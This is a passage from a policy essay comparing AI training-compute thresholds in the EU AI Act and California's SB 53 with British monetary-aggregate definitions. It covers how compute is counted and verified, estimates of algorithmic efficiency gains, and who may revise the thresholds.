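One objection to comparing compute thresholds with British definitions of money is that compute is easier to measure. "Money" was a vague idea that officials tried to capture with successive lists of deposits, whereas an operation is something a chip does, and a developer with good records can count operations. If that is right, lawmakers may still put a threshold in the wrong place, but they should avoid the repeated redefinitions that £M3 and its successors went through.

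### The case for compute

Much of the objection that compute can be measured more reliably than money is sound, because every multiplication takes time and electricity on a particular chip. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, at 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares a count of operations to the distance a car has travelled.

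An operation is also a steadier unit than the pound. Inflation reduced the real value of the £100,000 limit in M2, and the devaluation of 1967 raised the sterling value of dollar accounts overnight, but 10^25 operations is the same quantity in 2026 as it was in 2023. Abbey National's conversion into a bank raised M3 by about 11 per cent, whereas an AI laboratory's conversion from a non-profit into a public company does not change its training totals.

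Compute thresholds can also tolerate larger errors than monetary targets could. The target ranges for £M3 were four percentage points wide, so a 10 per cent break in the series could ruin a year's figures. Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is not critical while training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 per cent error equals a little over two months of growth, and a twofold error equals six months.

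### One training run, two totals

Developers can count operations from the model's design, at six per parameter per token, or from the hours their chips ran. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 250 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, using 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, for 25 days. The first method gives 6 × 250 billion × 6 trillion, or 9.0 × 10^24 operations. The chips ran for 6 million chip-hours and could have performed 2.14 × 10^25 operations in that time at peak speed.

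Chips never sustain their peak speed, because they wait for data and for one another. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, says that language-model training usually reaches 20 to 60 per cent of the peak.

| Method | Total for the invented run | Against the European threshold of 10^25 |
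|---|---|---|
| Design of the model | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Chip-hours at 20% of peak | 4.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Chip-hours at 50% of peak | 1.07 × 10^25 | Above |
| Chip-hours at 60% of peak | 1.28 × 10^25 | Above |

The chip-hour total and the design total agree if the chips ran at 42 per cent of their peak. At 50 per cent, which the European Commission assumes in its worked examples, the chip-hour total puts the model over the threshold. The developer should know the true share, but engineers often calculate it by dividing the tokens processed per second by the most the chips could process, given the model's design. A chip-hour total based on that figure will match the design total almost automatically, so the match is little evidence that either total is right.

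Some estimates of training compute differ because the methods count different operations. The simple formula omits some of the computation that relates distant words in long texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.8 × 10^25. Estimates based on chip-hours may include calculations that the computer repeats to save memory, which the Commission does not require developers to count.

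Among 23 models with enough published detail to try both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two totals differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both totals and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Their annex instead specifies the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. If the invented company's totals were 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.28 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.07 × 10^25. That would put the model over a threshold that its design total was below.

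The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate compute and permits an error of 30 per cent, so a reported total of 9.0 × 10^24 operations can stand for anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. An estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could belong to a model on either side of the 10^25 threshold. In their catalogue of breaks in the British money series, Topping and Bishop counted a break as large if it changed the amount outstanding by 0.1 per cent. The Bank of England measured deposits far more precisely than developers are now required to measure compute.

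### Which operations count

The Bank could be so exact because banks knew what they owed their customers and reported it. In June 1989 the private sector had £160.8 billion in building society shares and deposits, and the dispute was over whether to count it as money, not over the amount. Similarly, a developer with perfect records of its computing operations still faces the question of which ones to count.

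The table compares the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the recommendations of Erben and colleagues, and the definition in California's SB 53, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Operations used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California's definition |
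|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Count | Count | Count |
| Writing synthetic training data | Count, unless the data are publicly accessible | Leave out if other developers could reuse the data | Not mentioned |
| Training a "teacher" whose output trains another model | Leave out | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Not mentioned |
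| Training models that the developer later merges | Count all of them | Count any shared base once, plus the separate work on each | Not mentioned |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count |
| Modifying another company's model | The modifier becomes a provider above a third of the original total | An open question | Only a company's own computing can make it a frontier developer |

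The Commission uses two definitions of training compute, so one model can have two correct totals. When a provider tests whether its model carries systemic risk, it counts everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. For other general-purpose models, the provider counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters.

A broad count of compute can far exceed a narrow one in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss 99.8 per cent of the operations. Erben and colleagues would include both, because the moves were useful only for training that program at that stage.

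Synthetic data can decide the invented company's legal status. Suppose a private model with 200 billion parameters wrote 4 trillion tokens, of which the company kept 1 trillion for its training text. At two operations per parameter per token, writing them took 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The Commission would add all of these to the 9.0 × 10^24 used in training, for a total of 1.06 × 10^25. If the company had put all 4 trillion tokens online, the total would have stayed at 9.0 × 10^24, the same as under Erben and colleagues' rule. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from the rest of the public internet. But a company that buys private synthetic data may not know how many operations the seller used.

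The Commission also treats failed experiments oddly. A developer must count the compute spent on discarded texts if it keeps others from the same batch, but if the experiment fails and it discards every text, it need not count any of that compute. The discarded texts in the first case did help to find the good ones, but a developer could reasonably argue about where one experiment ends and the next begins.

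The counting rules differ most for merged models. Suppose a developer trains ten models separately, with 10^25 operations each, and builds them into one larger model that uses different parts for different tokens. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 10^26. For this kind of merger, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10^25, because combining models adds much less capability than their total training compute would suggest. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit their rule to hide operations by joining one large model to several slightly smaller ones.

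Even the operation is a less constant unit than it seems. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and halving their length typically doubles the operations per second. Counting all operations equally is reasonable for the usual formats, because precision makes little difference to what a model learns from a given number of operations. But more radical designs replace most multiplications with simple additions. Erben and colleagues calculate from energy use that the six operations in the usual formula could fall to the equivalent of 0.16. That would reduce the invented run from 9.0 × 10^24 operations to 2.4 × 10^23, for a model of the same size trained on the same text.

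### Changing a model after training

In the Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The limit is a fraction because retraining a large model on a given amount of text takes more operations than retraining a small one. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original training compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

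If the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a company that knows this can add 6.7 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, but one that does not know can add only a twentieth as much. In California neither company would be a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, according to the California State Assembly.

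The Commission's fraction also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it with 2.5 × 10^24 more, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the second company would not normally become a provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's model is still under the threshold. The Commission calls the fraction an indicative criterion, so it can decide otherwise, and it expects few modifications to reach the fraction for now.

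Developers also keep changing their own models, much as the savings banks kept changing before 1981. Topping and Bishop saw "no uniquely correct way" to record such gradual change. The Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main training run starts. If the invented company released its model at 9.0 × 10^24 operations and added 3 × 10^23 every month, the model would cross the threshold in the fourth month, perhaps without its users noticing a change.

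The total excludes inference compute, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one attached any obligation to it. Whether a calculation counts can therefore depend on how its output is used. When a model writes a page of text, the operations count if the developer keeps the page private and trains the model on it before release, but not if a customer reads it.

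### The conventions inside M4

M4 also relies on conventions. Banks report both what they have lent to one another and what they have borrowed from one another, and the two totals should match, but they do not. Suppose banks report £500 billion of deposits from other banks but only £490 billion of loans to other banks. Some of the £10 billion difference may actually be deposits from non-bank financial companies, which M4 includes.

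Until September 2011 the Bank of England assigned 95 per cent of the sterling difference to those companies' deposits. Since then it has assigned 35 per cent. In this example the new rule would lower M4 by £6 billion, even though no deposits had moved.

Payments in progress need similar treatment, because the same money can appear on two banks' books while a cheque clears. The Bank adds 70.4 per cent of the sterling credits in transit at banks, and 84 per cent of those at building societies, to the private sector's deposits that pay no interest. Smaller banks report only once a quarter. Until 2008, statisticians estimated the building society figures by scaling up a sample.

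A statistician can defend these percentages as estimates, but nobody could find them by counting more carefully. They apply only to leftover amounts, so a badly chosen percentage cannot change M4 by more than the leftover amount. The conventions for compute can apply to whole training runs, as with the ten merged models whose total is either 10^25 or 10^26 operations, depending on the convention. Compute therefore depends more on convention than M4 does, even though each operation is a physical event.

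An arbitrary convention does little harm if it stays the same and affects everyone alike. The Bank can apply one percentage to the whole banking system and still get a usable growth rate. AI developers differ more in their methods, so a rule about synthetic data or merging may greatly change one company's total but not its rival's. This matters little for a model far below the threshold, but near it the rule can determine which of two similar models the law covers.

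### Who can check the total

All banks in Britain report to the Bank of England, and a loan from one bank to another should appear in both banks' returns. The Bank knows about the unexplained difference in M4 only because it receives two reports of the same loans. The compute total for a training run normally comes from the developer alone, which will have extra duties if the total exceeds the threshold.

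Heim and Koessler nevertheless list external verification among the advantages of compute. A cloud company that rents out chips could confirm how many a developer used, and for how long, without learning how the model works. California law also requires the Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model, to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify which models are covered.

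Erben and colleagues say a regulator could check a developer's design total against its chip-hour total, or against an estimate based on the electricity it used. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach, which is a loose test because the European and American thresholds are only tenfold apart. A developer that invented a consistent set of figures would also pass. Cloud companies' records would be stronger evidence, but about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. A developer can also split its work among several suppliers, and some developers and cloud companies belong to the same corporate group.

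Even complete and accurate cloud records would not establish the legal total. Suppose the invented company used another 4 million chip-hours for failed experiments and safety tests, which the Commission excludes. The cloud company would see 10 million chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10^25 operations at half the peak speed. This gives the regulator a rough ceiling, but only the developer's records can show that 9.0 × 10^24 of those operations belong in the total. Each exclusion may make the total a better guide to capability, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to check.

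Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues prefer that regulators count compute by hardware, and advise them not to exclude particular techniques. But their own rules leave out failed experiments and reusable synthetic data, so a regulator that followed them would also have to trust the developer's records.

People outside the company and the regulator have much less information. Critics of £M3 could argue from the figures the Bank published, but most compute totals are private, so even careful commentators can be badly wrong about how close models are to a threshold. *What is California's AI safety law*, an explainer from the American think tank Brookings, put the 10^26 threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Yet anyone can calculate from published figures that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already come within a factor of three.

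## Whether AI efficiency gains differ in kind from financial innovation

Even with a perfect count of training operations, a regulator would still need to know how much capability they produce, which changes as training methods improve. An optimist could argue that this problem is easier than the one that made Britain's monetary targets fail. Velocity mostly rose for three decades and then fell, and officials understood why only afterwards. Better training methods build on one another, and developers have little reason to return to worse ones. If the improvement is steady, a compute threshold is like the £100,000 limit in M2, which inflation eroded at a published rate. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, just as the Bank of England could have raised the limit.

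This argument depends on how steadily AI efficiency has improved and how well researchers can measure that improvement. They do not compare it with the velocity of money, so the comparison is an inference that must be judged by their figures.

### The eight-month estimate

The best-known estimate is from 2024 and describes the years before that. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, which showed how well each one predicted standard collections of text. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's average error from its size and the amount of training data:

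L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

Here L is the error, P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large the model. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more every year, as if later methods made a model larger than it was. They fitted the equation to the results to estimate how fast this "effective" size and "effective" data had grown.

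Effective model size and effective data together determine effective compute. If better methods double effective size every 12 months and effective data every 24 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. In the real data, the median doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The compute needed for a given performance therefore halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year.

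The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes later work on the model. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since called that assumption clearly false and accepts that it could have badly biased the result in either direction.

### Faster estimates, and a slower one

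A longer record needs a measure of capability that lasts, since models soon get nearly full marks on most tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model whose capability matched a test's difficulty would score 50 per cent. They then assumed that

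capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k shows how much extra compute helps and b shows how good the methods are. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

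Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in it greatly changes the estimated gain. The gain is about 4 times a year with k from Llama 2 alone and about 20 with k from Llama 3.1 alone. With statistical error included, the range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Other methods have produced both higher and lower estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a gain of about 3.5 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to trace how the least training compute needed to reach each level of capability fell over time. The median gain was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was 60. These figures include later stages of training,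 and they describe how quickly followers can reach a level that others have already reached. That is the relevant rate for a regulator worried about imitations that need little compute, but the leaders may improve at a different rate.

In February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* noted three similar halving times, of six to eight months. One was the 2024 estimate and another came from the prices of open models. The third was a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

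In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thought that the compute needed for a given capability was falling several-fold a year. His best guess, counting all stages of training, was about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. One of his simpler cases implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. It compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute to train and does far better on a broad exam.

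All these estimates come from models that companies happened to build. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment instead. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Switching from the oldest text to the newest improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Together, the two changes were equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.57 each year, well below the other estimates.

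Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European threshold. They expect some improvements to show their full value only in larger models. They also think careful selection of text may matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Their experiment separates causes better than the historical studies do, but it provides less evidence about the models that laws are meant to cover.

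### Gains that depend on scale

An efficiency improvement may save a larger share of compute in a large run than in a small one. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented figures for a design that uses only part of a model for each token. In the example, using the design is equivalent to having 1.1 times as much compute in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as much in a run of 10^25.

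Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such effects in the history of AI. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and of the LSTM, an older design it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the other improvements they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the size of the reduction did not seem to depend on scale.

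Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to typical compute levels for 2023 and credit the Transformer with a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted adds a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, compared with the 22,000 that the eight-month estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the Transformer and the better balance account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain. However, their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and a small error in the slope would change them greatly.

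If they are broadly right, some of the apparently steady invention was a few old ideas producing larger gains as developers built larger models. Raising compute then also raises efficiency, although the definition of effective compute treats them as two separate numbers to multiply. An annual rate of efficiency improvement measured while training runs were growing four- or fivefold a year may therefore be too high when they grow more slowly.

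The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline, much as velocity depended on the choice of monetary aggregate. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern models, each built in the same way but with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Davidson thinks the choice of baseline distorts companies' internal figures less, because the companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months earlier.

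The measured rate of progress also depends on the level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy in image recognition had halved every 7.7 months. For 88 per cent accuracy, the same approach gave a halving time of 0.67 months, or about three weeks. A law that lowers its threshold at the rate of algorithmic progress would have to specify whose progress it means, at which level of performance, and compared with what.

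### Indexing a threshold

Suppose 10^26 operations bought a certain capability in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order chose that number. If the requirement halves every h months, then after t months it is

10^26 / 2^(t/h)

If the requirement halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 22.6 over three years, to 4.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. If it halves every twelve months, it falls by a factor of 8, to 1.25 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

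| Assumed rate | Gain a year | Needed in October 2024 | Needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Halving every 12 months | 2× | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

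The highest figure in the table is about six times the lowest after one year and about 260 times the lowest after three. If the true annual gain is twice what lawmakers assumed, the threshold is wrong by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two and 8 after three. Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year is a 25-fold uncertainty after one year and a 15,625-fold uncertainty after three. Even with the narrower interval in the 2024 paper, the requirement for October 2026 could be anywhere between 6.8 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25.

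The table also depends on how capable a model trained with 10^26 operations would have been in 2023. That can only be estimated, because no model had used that many.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitors must watch a growing amount of compute, or a large amount from the start, to keep catching the same capability. It estimates that computing power per dollar improves by about 1.3 times a year. If the compute needed for a given capability also halves every eight months, the cost of that capability falls by a factor of about 3.7 a year. A training run that cost $100 million would cost about $2 million three years later, which many universities could afford. A threshold indexed to follow the capability would therefore gradually stop sparing small developers.

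The fall in velocity was numerically a much smaller problem than gains in algorithmic efficiency. The Governor of the Bank of England put the fall at 4 per cent a year, so after three years the economy needed about 13 per cent more money for the same spending. A compute threshold has more room for error, but an error of several hundredfold would defeat it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at 2 to 6 times a year. After three years, thresholds adjusted for the lowest and highest of these rates would differ by a factor of 27.

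A regulator could re-estimate the rate every year instead of committing to one for three years. Each error would then have less time to compound, but the regulator would be relying on a new estimate instead of an index. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, accepts that periodic updates could deal with better pre-training if nothing else were changing, but doubts that they would be enough because developers now also get capability from other sources.

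### Reasoning training, distillation and inference

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Its reasoning model o1, which Epoch AI thinks was probably built from GPT-4o, scored 77 and 95 per cent. The extra training took relatively little compute, and Epoch AI estimates that using the same amount for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, with about a fifth as much compute as the original training. A company that added the same proportion of compute to a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would reach 9.6 × 10^25, still below the American threshold.

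Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on such tests as they would have from about ten times the training compute. At the eight-month doubling rate, a tenfold gain takes about 27 months, so an index based on that rate would have been more than two years behind as soon as the method worked, at least for the skills these tests measure.

Records of AI capability show faster progress from about that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. According to a later Epoch AI analysis, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. The April acceleration came five months before the first reasoning models, so they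 cannot fully explain it. The detection method is also prone to false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tested theirs in 2025 on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38 per cent of the time. But on a separate measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, growth also sped up during 2024.

One comparison suggests that larger training runs do not fully explain the faster growth in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 6 points a year, that 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years. OpenAI released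 the two models less than a year apart, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Pre-training progress has not been steady either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so in the loss figures that OpenAI published in November. Those figures reflect any growth in compute as well as better methods, so they do not isolate the rate of efficiency gains, but they offer little support for a constant index.

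Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, causes a different difficulty because the student's training total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 per cent as much compute to train, so its efficiency appears to have risen about 33-fold. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 10^26 operations and a student of nearly equal ability with 3 × 10^24. Multiplying the student's compute by 33 gives the right effective compute, about 10^26. But if the developer spends 10^26 operations on the next student, it cannot expect the ability of a model trained with 3.3 × 10^27, because the student has no teacher that good to learn from. Epoch AI accepts that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down in such cases.

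Inference compute is the closest counterpart to velocity, since it concerns how much computation a model uses after training, as velocity concerns how often each pound is spent after a bank has created it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 78 cybersecurity tasks, along with 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, tasks that take people longer also need more tokens from the model, so a test with a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first and can understate what the model can do. Two users of the same model, with the same training compute, may therefore get different levels of capability depending on how much they pay for inference, and a regulator who tests the model with a small token budget may see less capability than either user.

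These changes resemble the introduction of high-interest cheque accounts more than the steady erosion of the M2 limit. A pound in such an account still counted as a pound in £M3, but it had become partly an investment. Similarly, an operation used in reasoning training counts the same as one used in pre-training, but it serves a different purpose.

### Five points of comparison

| Point | Velocity of British broad money | AI efficiency |
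|---|---|---|
| Direction | Mostly up until 1979, then down | Up, with some exceptions |
| Predictability | Poor from year to year | Poor: plausible rates differ many times over, and the pace has changed |
| Cause | Competition and deregulation, with some effect from controls | Mainly competition so far |
| Reversibility | High, because people can spend idle money at any time | Low for methods, high for inference compute |
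| Reach | Uneven between households, companies and financial institutions | Wide, but large developers may gain more |

Financial innovations have moved the velocity of money in both directions, while better training methods nearly always increase the capability gained from each operation. An account that pays interest lowers velocity by encouraging people to hold more money, while a credit card raises it by letting them hold less. This contrast is real, though it partly comes from comparing different things. Financial innovations also accumulate, and banks kept the ability to run cheque accounts that pay interest, even though the effects of such innovations on velocity varied in direction.

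The main exception arises from a commercial decision about model size. For any amount of training compute, some combination of model size and data gives the best results. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than this combination calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Patel and Han say that frontier models may exceed the best ratio of data to size by up to 100 times. Such a model has used more training compute than its ability required, so its compute total overstates what it can do. If running costs became less important, developers could return to the best ratio, and capability per training operation would jump without any new discovery.

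The clearest difference is reversibility. British households built up money in 2020 and 2021 and spent it later, so velocity fell and then recovered. A published training method stays available, so waiting will not correct a threshold that has become too high. Inference compute, however, can fall as well as rise, because a company can change how much compute its model uses per answer from one day to the next. Gains that depend on scale are partly reversible, because a developer that has to cut its budget keeps its methods but gets less from them.

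The timing of the efficiency gains is the best evidence about their cause. The eight-month estimate covers 2012 to 2023, and the first compute threshold appeared in October 2023, so a threshold cannot have caused those gains. Compute is expensive, so developers had an obvious reason to use less of it. The cause is harder to isolate in the British case, because the corset overlapped with competition between banks and building societies.

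Thresholds could still have started to influence developers since then. If so, training runs should cluster just below the thresholds, as reported incomes sometimes cluster just below the point where a higher tax begins. The public estimates are too rough to show this. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores have been wrong by an average factor of 2.2, so a run of 9 × 10^25 operations might appear anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure does not show clustering either. Some of its models were well below 10^26, which suggests it was saving money, because a company avoiding the threshold would have no reason to go far below it. Reports to state regulators will not show whether developers are avoiding the American threshold, since those that stay below it do not have to file. Some developers may deliberately stay below a threshold to avoid its duties, but the compute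 total alone cannot distinguish them from developers that are saving money.

Hard caps on the compute that researchers may use might have more influence on research than the current thresholds, none of which is a cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, thinks such caps could steer research towards methods that suit small compute budgets. That would be Goodhart's law in its original form, because the control would change the relationship it relied on.

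Barnett examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and nine needed almost no compute. He concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, whereas Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute might slow it substantially. They are measuring different stages of that progress. A small laboratory may be able to invent a method that only a large one can exploit fully, or whose value nobody notices until a large one tries it. Barnett's totals omit failed experiments and the secret methods of the leading companies.

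British financial innovation was also uneven, since the fall in the velocity of £M3 came from companies and financial institutions rather than households. But the Bank of England could use an average velocity if it could forecast one, whereas a compute threshold applies to each model separately. A threshold indexed to average efficiency gains would still be too high for a laboratory with unusually good methods, which is the kind the regulator most needs to notice, and too low for one with ordinary methods.

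## Who may change a definition, and how

Estimates of AI efficiency differ too much for a legislature to index a compute threshold years ahead, so somebody has to keep revising it by hand. The Bank of England published the monetary aggregates and could redefine them itself. Compute thresholds are part of statutes, which are harder to change, although the European Union's statute lets the Commission amend the number.

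| Definition | Who decides | Steps before a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British monetary aggregates in 1990 | Bank of England | Discussion paper in March, comments until the end of May | M2 trimmed and several series dropped; M4 unchanged |
| EU threshold | European Commission, by delegated act | Consultation of national experts; Parliament or the Council may object | Still 10^25 in August 2026 |
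| California's definition of a frontier model | Legislature, by a new law | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Still 10^26; first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's definition | Legislature, by a new law | An amending bill | Rewritten in March 2026, before the law took effect |

### The Bank of England's procedure in 1990

After Abbey National's conversion, the Bank studied the case for each of its broader aggregates and set out proposals in a discussion paper. It sent the paper to its usual readers, to analysts and commentators with a known interest, and to people who asked for it after seeing it mentioned in the Budget documents or the press. It received 14 replies, some of them from groups.

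According to the Bank of England, nobody objected to dropping M5 or the part of M1 that paid no interest. Most of the people who discussed M2 liked the idea of fitting it inside M4, but they disagreed on how to do it. Several wanted a Divisia index, which weights each asset by its usefulness for making payments. The Bank promised to consider this further and went ahead with its own proposals. It also decided to drop M4c, which its paper had hardly discussed, because the arguments against M5 applied equally to it. It expected to publish the first figures on the new basis on 29 November or 7 January, eight to ten months after the paper.

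To preserve continuity, the Bank planned to keep publishing M5 until it had separate figures for liquid assets to replace it. It also planned to keep publishing the components of the discontinued part of M1, so that readers could still calculate the total.

It is harder to establish how much changing definitions damaged credibility. The Bank's summary of the replies mentions no complaint that it changed its measures too often, but people who answer a statistical discussion paper are mostly specialists who can follow a redefinition. The Governor warned in 1986 that constant adjustment would damage confidence, but he was talking about targets. The government had raised its target range for 1982–83 by three percentage points and then met it, and the public had more reason to distrust that than a change of definition the Bank had explained in advance. By 1990 broad money had not had a target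 for three years. Nobody's legal duties depended on what M4 included, which probably also explains why so few people replied.

Moving a compute threshold would change legal duties and cause something like a break in series. On Epoch AI's count for mid-2025, lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would have raised the number of covered models from 2 to 33, with no change in what developers did. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature a yearly summary of the safety incidents that developers report. If the definition of a frontier model changes in 2028, readers will not be able to tell from a rise in reports that year whether AI has become more dangerous. The state could publish the count on both the old and the new basis for a while, as the Bank did with PSL2.

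### The European Commission's power

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, a regulation it adopts under a power the Act gives it. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, the provision mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for a change. Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or the Council can then block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

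The Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold by late August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. It has had less need to do so than an American legislature would, because it can designate a capable model below the threshold and exempt a harmless one above it. But it must do this one model at a time, which will become more burdensome if the number of models near the threshold grows as forecasters expect.

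The Commission can also change which models the law covers without amending the compute threshold. Its guidelines determine which operations count towards the total, and it can rewrite them without a delegated act. If it stopped exempting publicly accessible synthetic data, for instance, some models would cross 10^25. Anyone who tracked only amendments to Article 51 would miss the change, much as the Treasury's list of redefinitions in 1986 omitted the 10 per cent jump in £M3.

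### California's yearly recommendations

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update three definitions in SB 53: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets no end date for this duty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the duty to the possibility that efficiency gains will produce more capable and riskier models below 10^26 operations.

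The law requires the California Department of Technology to consider five matters:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with an instruction to align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
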